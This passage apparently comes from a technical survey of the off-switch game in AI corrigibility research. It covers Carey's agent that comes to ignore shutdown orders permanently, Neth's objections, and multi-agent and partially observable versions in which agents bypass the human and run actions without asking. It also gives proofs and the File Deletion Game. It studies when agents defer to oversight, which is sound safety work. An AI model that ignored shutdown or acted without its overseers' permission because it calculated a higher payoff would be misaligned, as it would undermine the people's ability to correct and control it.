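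Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so the games don't indicate how often real systems will fail. With the same payoffs and an error rate below about 6%, even the game without a button has a positive expected value if the human gives the best orders. A larger possible loss would lower that threshold.

Designers can check the agent's model by comparing its predictions with people's actual decisions. Milli and colleagues proposed building this check into the agent. It would obey every order for a fixed number of steps, then decide for itself only if its model had predicted those orders accurately. Carey's counterexample is an agent whose software treats two different actions as one. The human always chooses the better action, and the agent records a perfect prediction. After the trial period, the agent always chooses the worse action, so if the better one is shutting down, it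 permanently ignores shutdown orders.

The comparison has to use people's own records of what happened, because the agent's categories may contain the error. A tester can also introduce faults deliberately, such as a reversed sign, and see whether the agent still stops.

Carey would prefer to fix this with a small module that watches for shutdown orders and overrides the rest of the system, and that is simple enough for programmers to verify. Even if the rest of its code contained serious errors, the agent would need some small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or ignore it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. Gleave replies to this line of criticism that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, but accepts that some methods are more fragile than others.

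Another commenter on the post argues that a human's irrationality is mostly not a problem, as long as the agent knows exactly how she is irrational. If the agent knows that she often presses the wrong button, it can allow for that. But if it has a wrong theory of her mistakes, it will misread good instructions.

### Whether the agent values learning

Neth raises two objections to the deference result. An agent may not want to learn the human's preferences, and the human's decision may not reveal those preferences.

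The first objection concerns Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Neth gives reasons to doubt both:

- Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it.
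- An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also refuse free evidence.
- Exact conditionalisation takes too much computation for many realistic problems, so agents will only approximate it.
- A sensible agent will allow for some chance that its updating goes wrong. However small that chance is, there is some situation in which the agent does best to refuse information.

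But deferring to a rational human in the original game doesn't require the agent to learn anything, because her decision takes effect automatically. Whatever U is, her decision is at least as good as the agent's own, so an agent that dislikes risk has no reason to refuse it. An agent that updates badly can still carry it out. Neth accepts in a footnote that aversion to information matters when the agent hears her answer and then chooses for itself.

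If the human makes mistakes, an agent's attitude to risk affects whether it defers. A risk-averse agent might value an option by starting from the worst possible payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and shutdown 0, the agent is 90% sure that its action is good, and the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring and bypassing the human both have an expected utility of 8, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. The risk-averse agent values bypassing at −10 + 20 × 0.9² = 6.2 and deferring at about 6.4, so it defers, which reduces the chance of harm from 10% to 1%.

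Now suppose the agent is only 20% sure that the action is good. Deferring has an expected utility of 1, but the risk-averse agent values it at −1.2, so it switches itself off. With equal stakes, this kind of risk aversion makes an agent less likely to bypass the human and more likely to switch itself off. This makes the agent less useful but doesn't undermine the human's control.

### Misleading answers

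Neth's second objection is harder to answer. The confident assistant from earlier thinks that a booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. If the user's answer has probability ε of being the opposite of what she really prefers, deferring earns 40.5 − 41ε on average, and booking without asking still earns 40. The assistant therefore books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%.

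The limit is this low because the assistant has little to lose by booking. Booking an unwanted room loses 5 on average, while booking a wanted one gains 45. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal would lower the assistant's confidence that the user wants the room from 90% to about 16%. The assistant would still book it, because a 16% chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5.

Neth assumes the human errs equally often whatever the stakes. The result changes if she is more careful when more is at stake. Suppose she follows the rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for human mistakes, with β = 5. She wrongly refuses a room worth 5 about 27% of the time, but a room worth 45 only about once in 8,000 times. Her overall error rate is 6.3%, five times Neth's limit, yet Δ is about +0.18 and the assistant still defers. To check this assumption, we need to know which decisions people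 get wrong as well as how many.

Neth notes that answers can mislead because the assistant mishears the user, or because she lies, deceives herself or misleads it for strategic reasons. Mishearing is the easiest to fix. If the error rate is 2% and errors are independent, the assistant could ask twice and cancel the booking only if it hears a refusal both times. Deferring would then earn about 40.46, which is better than bypassing her. But the chance of wrongly going ahead with a bad booking would rise from 2% to about 4%. Asking twice also won't help if she is deceiving herself, because she will probably give the same answer both times.

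Strategic lying is less likely if the human and the agent really share the same payoffs. Benavoli and colleagues show that the human then has no incentive to deceive the agent, although they note an exception for a human whose choices contain random noise. If people have reasons to lie to an agent, that suggests the agent isn't pursuing what they value.

Even a human who makes no mistakes can leave an agent unsure what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for actions that are optimal under two different goals. For example, suppose an action is the only best choice under one goal and one of two equally good choices under another. If the agent initially thinks the goals are equally likely, seeing her choose that action raises the probability of the first goal to only 2/3. This uncertainty matters if the agent must then choose what to do next, but not in the original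 off-switch game, where the agent only needs to know whether U is positive.

One reply to Neth is that an agent shouldn't always defer to a human whose answers are unreliable. Neth agrees that bypassing her can be reasonable if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If the human's answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, and Neth expects those beliefs to be just as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. In an example of Russell's, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Neth argues that an AI confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

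Another reply is that failures to defer may be rare. Neth responds that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and that misleading answers are common enough to make failures a real possibility. Proofs about every possible agent therefore require strong assumptions, which real agents may not meet, because weaker ones don't guarantee deference.

Neth is right that the guarantee is lost, but this is less serious for someone assessing a particular agent, because they can measure how often people mislead it and recalculate Δ. The agent still has an incentive to defer if Δ stays positive across all plausible error rates and initial beliefs, but the theorem is little reassurance if a small change in either makes Δ negative.

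### How the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the human by a fixed rule that gives the probability of each choice. In game theory, players normally choose what is best for them, so a human who follows such a rule isn't really a player. Wängberg and colleagues make her one by treating her mistakes as rational choices. She maximises her true utility when she is right and its exact opposite when she is wrong. Chance decides which utility function she has, and the agent doesn't find out.

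There are four cases, because a booking can be good or bad and the user can be right or wrong about it. In this example, the booking has a 3/4 chance of being worth +6 and a 1/4 chance of being worth −10, and the user is right about 80% of good bookings and 90% of bad ones.

| Booking | User's decision | Probability | Payoff from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.600 | 6 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.150 | 0 |
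| Bad | Right | 0.225 | 0 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0.025 | −10 |

Deferring earns 3.6 − 0.25 = 3.35 on average and bypassing earns 2, so Δ is 1.35. The formula in the paper's proof is correct, but the theorem statement uses the probability that the human is right about bad actions where it should use the probability that the human is wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues object that modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive. With two options, the assumption makes no difference to the calculation, because a wrong choice is always the worse one. With three or more, someone could make a small mistake without choosing the worst option, and the model would exaggerate the harm.

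They also object that the agent in this model never learns the human's preferences from her behaviour. They propose a signalling game instead, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Chance first determines the human's tastes and the random noise in her choices. Her message is a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The agent uses them to estimate her tastes, and then adopts a new recipe, keeps the old one or defers to her. If it defers, she compares the two recipes, and the noise is more likely to make her choose the worse one when they are close in quality.

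Benavoli and colleagues prove that the original results carry over to this game. An uncertain agent always does best to defer to a rational human. If the human's choices are noisy, the agent's uncertainty is necessary for deferring but not sufficient.

They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent received 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, which follows directly from the theorem because a single estimate leaves the agent nothing to learn. Three methods that also represented uncertainty, with different degrees of accuracy, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions, which suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be enough. Benavoli and colleagues warn against neural networks that provide no measure of uncertainty, but the warning doesn't apply to networks that provide one.

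Sometimes a person can't rank the options. She may be unable to tell two recipes apart, or one may taste better while the other is healthier. Benavoli and colleagues model the first case by assigning a set of possible payoffs to deferring, one for each recipe, and subtracting a small penalty for her indecision. A cautious agent defers only if the worst payoff in the set is at least as good as its best alternative, while a permissive agent defers if the best payoff meets that standard. Whether an agent defers may therefore depend on which rule it uses, even if its beliefs stay the same.

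If the human has several competing aims, each option has several payoffs, and one option clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Deferring to a rational human is still not clearly worse for an uncertain agent, but bypassing her may not be clearly worse either, in which case no single Δ determines which the agent should choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect agents to defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it. An assessor should find out what the agent does when options can't be ranked, and a designer could have it ask the human by default.

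A fixed error rate can also hide changes in the human's reliability. Suppose the stakes are ±10, the agent is 75% sure of its action, and she errs 5% of the time when rested and 45% of the time when tired. If she is tired half the time, she errs 25% of the time on average, and Δ is 0. But if the agent can tell how tired she is, Δ is +2 when she is rested and −2 when she is tired, so the agent bypasses her when she is tired. Assessors should therefore measure error rates separately for different workloads, stakes and ways of presenting a proposal. In this example, scheduling important decisions for when she is rested would fix the problem.

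### More than one agent

An agent that defers when alone may stop deferring when other agents are active. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask a marketing manager, who knows how profitable both campaigns would be but makes noisy choices with β = 1.

If only one campaign runs, the company gets that campaign's full value. If both run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Both agents want the company to do well, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case.

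An agent on its own would defer, because 0.48 is just below the threshold σ²/(2β) = 0.5. The table below gives the expected payoffs when both agents are active, with agent 1's listed first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 bypasses | Agent 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 bypasses | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by bypassing the manager whatever agent 2 does. Since agent 1 will bypass her, agent 2 also does better by bypassing her. Either agent would do worse by scrapping its own campaign in all four cases. So the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to bypass her, although each expects to do worse than if both had deferred.

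Each agent worries that the manager will run only the other campaign. By launching its own, it diverts part of the budget from the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. The agents share a payoff, but their different beliefs are enough to make them compete.

### The marginal-contribution test

Agrawal and colleagues give a simple test for whether an agent will defer when another agent acts. It applies the single-agent test to the amount the first agent's action adds to the total, given that the other action is going ahead. If agent 2's campaign is running, adding agent 1's changes the total from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, so agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. If agent 1's campaign is running, agent 2's marginal contribution is 0.6u₂ − 0.6u₁.

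| | Alone | Agent 1, if 2 launches | Agent 2, if 1 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected contribution | 0.48 | 0.384 | 0.576 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Threshold for deferring | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Choice | Defer | Bypass | Bypass |

Agent 1 stops deferring even though sharing the budget reduces its expected contribution by a fifth. Sharing also reduces the variance by about two-thirds, and the threshold falls with the variance. The test covers only the case where the other agent acts. If the other agent defers, the manager has more options, and an assessor has to calculate the payoffs in full.

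If the campaigns had separate budgets, the total would be u₁ + u₂. Agent 1's marginal contribution would then be u₁, as if it were alone, and the other campaign wouldn't affect its choice. The manager could also judge each campaign separately, because under this model of human error, the probability that she approves one doesn't depend on the value of the other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when payoffs add up like this, any number of agents that would each defer alone also defer together. If each would strictly prefer to defer when alone, then all of them deferring is the only stable outcome in which no agent randomises.

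This result is called knife-edge because a small departure from additive payoffs can break it. For example, suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. An agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 would defer if it were the only agent, but the bonus raises its marginal contribution to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5. An agent that expects 0.1 would still defer with the same bonus. So a small interaction between agents mainly matters for those already close to bypassing the human.

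Dable-Heath and colleagues had earlier found particular combinations of beliefs that make agents defer in games with several agents. Agrawal and colleagues suggest making payoffs closer to additive or rewarding agents for coordinating to defer. They also think communication between agents might help, but it could make matters worse if agents misrepresent what they know. In the advertising example, one could start by addressing the agents' disagreement about the campaigns. If each agent thought equally well of both campaigns, its expected marginal contribution would be zero, and it would defer to the manager even if the other agent had already launched.

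## Solving the game when each side sees only part of the situation

The calculations so far assume that a human who makes no mistakes can tell whether the agent's action is good, but often she can't. A coding agent may have read thousands of lines that its user has never opened, while the user knows things about her own computer that the agent doesn't. In a paper in the April 2025 AAAI proceedings, Garber and colleagues built a version of the off-switch game for this situation. They point out that the shutdown problem is most worrying for powerful agents, which are also the most likely to know things that people don't.

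### The partially observable off-switch game

A *partially observable off-switch game* has four parts:

- A set of *states*. Each state describes everything that affects the payoff, including what the human wants.
- A *prior*, which gives the probability of each state before anyone has seen anything.
- An *observation structure*, the rule that says what each side sees in each state. The rule can involve chance, so it can describe a noisy sensor, and what one side sees can be correlated with what the other sees.
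- Two payoffs for each state, one if the action goes ahead and one if it doesn't. Human and agent receive the same payoff.

Chance picks a state, and each player privately receives an observation. The players then have the same moves as in the original game. Each player's policy can depend only on that player's own observation, so the agent's policy assigns one of three moves to each of its possible observations, and the human's assigns one of two moves to each of hers.

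An *optimal policy pair* is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected common payoff. Neither player needs to randomise, because a random policy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of fixed policies, and an average can't be higher than the largest of them.

The game has one round. The payoff depends on the state and on whether the action happens, but not on who made the decision, so asking the human carries no penalty. The human is rational. Both players know the rules, including the prior and the observation structure, and they can coordinate on the best pair of policies. In the original game, a rational human and no penalty for asking were enough to guarantee that the agent deferred, so if the agent bypasses the human here, the cause must be how information is split between them.

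### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues' main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files with an agent's help. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that is equally likely to work only on version 1.0 (legacy code) or only on version 2.0 (modern code), and only the agent knows which.

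| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Code that matches the system deletes the files, and works faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete anything. Not running the code is worth 0. Each of the four combinations of code and version has probability 1/4.

Suppose the agent always waits. The user then learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she switches the agent off. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

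Now suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user again switches the agent off on version 1.0 and lets the code run on version 2.0. The code runs in three of the four states, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

No other pair does as well. We can check this by going through the four sets of observations on which the agent might wait. When it doesn't wait, it chooses the better of running the code and switching itself off. Running the code without asking is worth 1 on average for legacy code and 0 for modern code.

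| When the agent waits | What it does otherwise | When the user allows the code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Runs legacy code, and gets 0 from modern code either way | She has no say | 1/2 |
| Legacy code only | Gets 0 from modern code either way | On version 1.0 | 3/4 |
| Modern code only | Runs legacy code | On version 2.0 | 7/4 |
| Always | | On version 2.0 | 1 |

Always deferring lowers the payoff in this game by 3/4, from the optimal pair's 7/4 to 1. Two players who could see everything would run the code only when it matched the system and would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The optimal pair earns 1/4 less than that because the agent sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0.

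### Why a rational human doesn't restore deference

The user follows the same policy in the last two rows of the table. It always leads to the right decision for modern code and the wrong one for legacy code, which she blocks on the version where it would work and allows on the version where it would fail.

The incentive to defer therefore depends on what the agent has seen. With legacy code, deferring earns (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 on average and bypassing her earns 1, so Δ is −3/2. With modern code, deferring earns (0 + 5)/2 = 5/2 on average and both alternatives earn 0, so Δ is +5/2. Legacy code comes up half the time, so an agent that always defers loses an average of half of 3/2, which is the 3/4 above.

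On version 1.0, the user is right to block code of unknown type, and a more intelligent person with the same information would do the same. Her choice can depend only on her system version, so she has to use one policy for both kinds of code. The best policy is the one that suits modern code, where more is at stake.

This complicates the advice to measure how often people err. If the agent always waits, this perfectly rational user makes the wrong decision in half of all cases, namely all those with legacy code. An assessor therefore needs a separate error rate for each thing the agent might observe.

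The human can also learn something when the agent waits. In the optimal pair for the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the agent's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe deferring as implicit communication, which can carry one bit of information. An agent that always asks conveys no information by asking, but one that asks selectively has to make the other decisions without her. The user could also infer the code type when the agent doesn't ask, but only after the code has run.

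### When one side's observation is redundant

The agent can safely leave every decision to the human if the agent's observation is *redundant*. An observation is redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what the other side already sees. Formally, the agent's observation is redundant if it is independent of the state given the human's observation. For example, the agent's observation is redundant if it sees only a one-line summary of an error log that the human is reading in full.

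Proposition 4.3 of the paper covers both directions:

- If the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits.
- If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never waits.

Garber and colleagues prove this using a general theorem about noisy observations, but there is a more direct argument. Take any policy pair, and consider only the cases in which the human sees one particular thing, such as a certain error log. The agent's observation, and so its decision, may still vary among these cases. But because the agent's observation is redundant, this variation is unrelated to the state. The action therefore goes ahead with the same probability p in every state that fits the log. The average payoff is p times the average from acting, plus 1 − p times the average from not acting, which can't exceed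 the larger of the two averages. If the agent waits, the human can get that larger average by choosing the option with the higher average. The same holds for everything she might see, so no policy pair has a higher average payoff than one in which the agent always waits and she chooses this way.

The proof for a redundant human observation swaps the roles. For each observation, the agent can get the larger average payoff by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off, so it never needs to ask the human. Neither proof requires either side to see the whole state. Even a human who knows very little can make the final decision without lowering the payoff, as long as the agent knows nothing the human doesn't.

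Garber and colleagues also prove a version that applies to particular observations. Suppose an agent shares its whole screen with the user in some sessions but not in others. In sessions where it knows she has seen everything it has seen, it can always wait without lowering the expected payoff, whatever it does in the other sessions. Sending her a report she may not have opened doesn't meet this condition, because the agent doesn't know she has the information. Conversely, where the agent knows exactly what she has seen, it never needs to wait.

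The original off-switch game is a special case in which the state is U. The human sees U, and the agent's observation is blank whatever U is. A blank observation is redundant, so the agent can always defer, which is the first part of Theorem 1 from the 2017 paper. In the File Deletion Game neither observation is redundant, so Proposition 4.3 doesn't apply.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which adapts the game, calls it the most general variant of the off-switch game. That is fair with regard to information, but the game leaves out noisy human choices, penalties for asking questions and additional agents, which other variants include.

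Full redundancy on the human's side is probably rare, because people usually know something about their own preferences that an agent doesn't. Redundancy on the agent's side is easier to arrange for a short command than for a change to a large codebase. Most real cases will fall between the two and require solving the game.

### Solving small games

Garber and colleagues solve a small game by listing every policy the human could follow. The method has four steps.

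1. For each combination of a human observation and an agent observation, calculate the average gain from acting compared with not acting, and multiply it by the probability of that combination.
2. List the human's possible policies. If she has n possible observations, there are 2ⁿ.
3. For each of her policies, find the agent's best move for each thing it might see, by comparing waiting, bypassing her and switching off.
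4. Keep the pair with the highest total. If not acting is worth something other than 0, add its average payoff.

The third step is quick because, once we fix the human's policy, the agent's choice after one observation doesn't affect its utility after another.

We can also list the sets of observations on which the agent waits, as in the table for the File Deletion Game, and find the human's best reply to each. Listing policies for whichever side has fewer possible observations takes less work. If a user might be in any of 1,000 situations but the agent's check has only three possible results, there are eight sets to try. If the human's observation shows that the action is good whatever the agent has seen, she should allow it, and we can skip policies in which she doesn't.

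When both sides have many observations, the list becomes too long. Ten observations each give 1,024 cases, and 30 each give over a billion.

If we start from any pair of policies and improve each in turn until neither player can do better alone, we can end up with a pair that is far from optimal. This can happen in the File Deletion Game. Suppose the agent waits with legacy code and switches itself off with modern code, and the user allows the code only on version 1.0. Given the user's policy, waiting with legacy code earns 3/2 and running it at once earns 1, so the agent should wait. With modern code, waiting would earn −5/2, so the agent should switch itself off. Since the agent waits only with legacy code, the user is right to allow the code only on version 1.0. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, but together they earn 3/4, which is less than the agent would earn by always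 waiting and less than half of what the optimal pair earns.

In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) trace the difficulty of team decisions to the lack of a simple way to tell whether a pair of policies is the best overall. Policies that are best replies to each other are relatively easy to find, but they may not be the best pair.

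### Why large games are hard to solve

Garber and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any policy pair in a given partially observable off-switch game has an expected payoff of at least a given number k. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

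Checking a proposed policy pair is easy because it only requires adding up the payoff for every combination of observations. Garber and colleagues show that finding a good pair is hard by translating MAX-CUT, an NP-complete problem, into an off-switch game. In MAX-CUT, we are given a network of points, some of them linked, and must decide whether we can divide the points into two groups with at least k links between the groups.

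For a network of n points, the translation works like this:

1. Chance picks two points independently, and may pick the same point twice. The human sees only the first and the agent sees only the second.
2. Acting pays n² if a link joins the two points, −n⁴ if they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Not acting pays 0.
3. The agent should never bypass the human. Whatever point it sees, she might have the same one, and the loss of n⁴ outweighs everything they could gain from linked points.
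4. The action therefore happens only if the agent waits and the human allows it. To avoid the same loss, the points on which she allows it must all be different from the points on which the agent waits.
5. These two sets of points give a division of the network. There are n² equally likely pairs of points and each link between the sets pays n², so each such link adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff.

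A policy pair with an expected payoff of at least k therefore exists exactly when some division has at least k links between the groups. For example, a triangle has three points and three links. If the human allows the action only on the first point and the agent waits on the other two, two of the nine possible combinations of points give a payoff of 9 each, so the expected payoff is 2. No policy pair has an expected payoff of 3, because any division of the triangle into two groups leaves at least one link inside a group.

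Similar results are much older than the off-switch game. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that team decisions are at least this hard when each member has different information, even for two people with two choices each. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) restates the result for AI agents that share a payoff, act once and can't exchange information. Garber and colleagues add that the problem isn't easy even under the off-switch game's simple rules, where the human's choice matters only when the agent waits.

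NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Tsitsiklis and Athans accept that average difficulty may matter more in practice, and they describe an easier case with two sensors. In the off-switch game, this case requires that the action is either good or bad, with fixed stakes, and that the two sides' observations are independent given whether it is good or bad. The human can then rank her observations by how strongly they favour the action and allow it above some cut-off. With n possible observations, there are only n + 1 cut-offs to try, instead of 2ⁿ policies. The agent's best reply is to bypass her when its own evidence strongly favours the action, switch itself off when the evidence is strongly against it, and wait for her decision in between.

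The File Deletion Game doesn't fit this pattern. Its stakes vary, and once we know whether the code matches the system, the version number reveals the code type. The chance of a match is 1/2 on either version, so version 2.0 favours running the code only because its stakes are different. Games like this can be hard to solve because whether one side's observation counts for or against the action depends on what the other side has seen.

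An agent trained on a large game may never find the optimal pair. Garber and colleagues say that their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds the optimum, and that other algorithms may behave differently. An agent could therefore defer more or less than the theory predicts just because the game is too hard for it to solve.

### The agent-unaware human

The optimal pair also requires the human to know the agent's policy and work out what it means to be asked. Garber and colleagues therefore study an *agent-unaware human*, who infers nothing from the fact that the agent waited. She allows the action if its average value, given only her own observation, is higher than that of not acting. They think this is more realistic, and cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other. The agent-unaware human reasons one step,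 as if the agent chose its moves at random.

This makes the game easy to solve, even with many observations:

1. For each thing the human might see, average the gain from acting over all the states that fit. She allows the action if the average is positive and switches the agent off if it is negative.
2. For each thing the agent might see, calculate the expected payoffs of waiting, bypassing her and switching off, given her policy. The agent takes the highest.

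The number of calculations grows only polynomially with the size of the game, since neither step requires listing whole policies. The second step needs a small correction, because the version in the paper's appendix has the agent bypass the human whenever that is better than waiting, even if switching off would be better still. Suppose an action is worth +1 in a state where she would block it and −3 in an equally likely state where she would allow it. On average, waiting earns −1.5, bypassing her earns −1 and switching off earns 0, so the agent should switch itself off. The paper's definition of the resulting pair of policies also has "aware" where it should have "unaware".

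In the File Deletion Game, the agent-unaware user blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, as in the optimal pair. The agent again runs legacy code without asking, and they earn 7/4. So the agent's choice to bypass the user doesn't depend on any subtle signal to her, and she doesn't even need to know that the agent chooses when to ask.

In other games, the human's unawareness leads to worse outcomes. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the human sees 1, 2 or 3, the agent sees A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

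| | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Human sees 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Human sees 3 | −4 | −4 |

An agent-unaware human allows the action only if she sees 1, because its average value is −1/2 when she sees 2 and −4 when she sees 3. The agent's best reply is always to wait for her decision, which gives them an average payoff of 2/6 = 1/3. If she understood the agent's policy, the agent could wait when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B. She would then know that the agent saw A whenever it waits, so she would allow the action if she sees 1 or 2, raising their average payoff to 3/6 = 1/2. In this example, the agent defers more often when the human doesn't understand its policy, and both earn less.

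Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example with higher stakes and a penalty of 100 for asking the human. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket, which the human operator can't see. The grab is worth +430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken. The robot thinks she is equally likely to have these payoffs or to be a different kind of operator, who wouldn't want to stop the grab whether or not the bracket is broken.

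If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, the operator treats a question as a warning and stops the grab. Asking then gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 when the bracket is broken, or 96 per grab overall, since the chance of a broken bracket is 30%. But an operator who doesn't treat the question as a warning expects the grab to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so she lets the robot go ahead. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above about 34%. The robot predicts that she won't intervene, so it grabs without asking and the stack topples.

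Tong attributes the harm to questions that aren't credible as warnings, and recommends interfaces that make them credible or rare enough to be informative. But part of the harm arises because Tong's model lets the robot only act or ask. If the robot could also switch itself off, as in the off-switch game, switching off would be better than toppling the stack unless the other kind of operator stood to gain more than 840 from the dangerous grab. A designer could therefore prevent many such accidents by letting the agent withdraw its own proposal.

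### Whether optimal bypassing is undesirable

The optimal policy pair by definition gives the human the highest expected payoff, so it isn't obvious why anyone should object if that pair has the agent bypass her. Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to understand an agent's incentives whether or not shutdown is good. They also argue that the payoff function may not represent everything the human wants. They interpret it as the function closest to what she acts to maximise, and point to research showing that most such functions can't express some complex preferences. An agent that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff may therefore be acting against her wishes.

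The payoff function doesn't account for who makes the decision. Suppose the user in the File Deletion Game dislikes having code run without her permission, and each time it happens lowers her payoff by d. The agent bypasses her half the time, so always waiting is better for her if d/2 is more than 3/4. This means d must be more than 1.5, which is half the value of a successful deletion on version 1.0. A designer who knew about this preference could include it in the payoff and solve the game again. The preference is therefore a reason to write a better payoff function, but it doesn't show that an optimal agent should defer more than its payoff requires.

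Preferences nobody has thought to write down are a bigger problem. Suppose in one case in a hundred, whatever the code type, running the code would destroy files the user needs. The payoff function doesn't include this loss, but she would notice it if the agent asked. When the code is legacy, bypassing her is worth 1 minus a hundredth of the loss, while waiting is worth about −1/2. Always waiting is therefore better if the loss is more than about 150. That is 30 times the largest payoff in the table, but a person's only copy of several years' work could easily be worth that much more than a routine clean-up.

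The case for deferring more than the calculated optimum is strong when the human can recognise a bad outcome that she couldn't have specified in advance. If she overlooks the same things as the agent, the case is weak. For example, when she decides by the same incomplete payoff function as the agent, asking her won't reveal anything the function leaves out.

The optimal pair also depends only on average payoffs, not on how harm is distributed. In the File Deletion Game, the agent bypasses the user where the worst outcome is −1 and waits where it is −5. The optimal pair would be the same if the −1 stood for a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. Following that approach, a designer could let the agent run routine code without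 asking but require it to wait whenever a severe loss is possible, even if waiting lowers the expected payoff.

Garber and colleagues describe bypassing as disabling the off switch and acting, but an agent that runs legacy code without asking doesn't need to disable anything. The two are equivalent in their model because the game ends after one decision, so a working switch has no further use. Freedman and Gleave noted that outside the model, an agent can act without asking and still stop when told to. The File Deletion Game gives the agent a reason to act without asking, but not to disable the switch.

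## Predicting how more information or communication changes deference

In the File Deletion Game, the agent runs some code without asking because it knows the code type and the user doesn't. A designer might try to fix this by telling the user more, telling the agent less, or letting the agent send the user messages. Each of these works if it leaves the agent knowing nothing the user doesn't know, because the agent can then always wait without lowering the expected payoff. But Garber and colleagues proved that a partial version of any of these changes can make the agent wait less often.

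### What counts as more information

Suppose a user can see her full version number, such as 1.1, until an update hides everything after the first digit. The full number already included the first digit, so she loses information and gains none. Garber and colleagues use this idea to define one observation structure as *more informative* than another if adding noise to what each side sees under the first produces what they see under the second.

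Noise here means any rule, possibly random, for replacing one observation with another, such as hiding a digit or misreporting a sensor reading one time in ten. The rule has to treat each side's observation separately, so what the human sees after the noise is applied can't depend on what the agent saw. The two sides' noise may share randomness, such as a public coin flip that decides which sensors fail.

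If "noise" didn't have to be added to each side's observations separately, it could make the human better informed. Suppose someone flips two coins, and an action is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees only the first coin and the agent only the second, the highest expected value they can achieve is 3/4. To achieve it, the agent acts at once if its coin is heads and waits if it is tails, and the human then allows the action only if hers is heads. Now suppose instead that the human learns only whether the coins differ, and the agent sees nothing. Together they know less, since they can't tell which coin landed heads, but their expected value rises to 1 because the human's observation now depends on both coins.

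Under Garber and colleagues' definition, more information never lowers the pair's best achievable payoff. Players with better observations can add noise to recreate the worse ones and then follow whatever policies were best before, so they can at least match the old payoff. If the noise depends on a public coin, they can pretend that it landed on whichever side gives the higher average payoff. Conversely, if one structure is not more informative than another, there is some game in which it gives a lower best payoff. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, proved the general result for players who share a payoff. Their result extends to two players the older result that free information never hurts a rational person who decides alone.

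### Why a higher payoff can require less waiting

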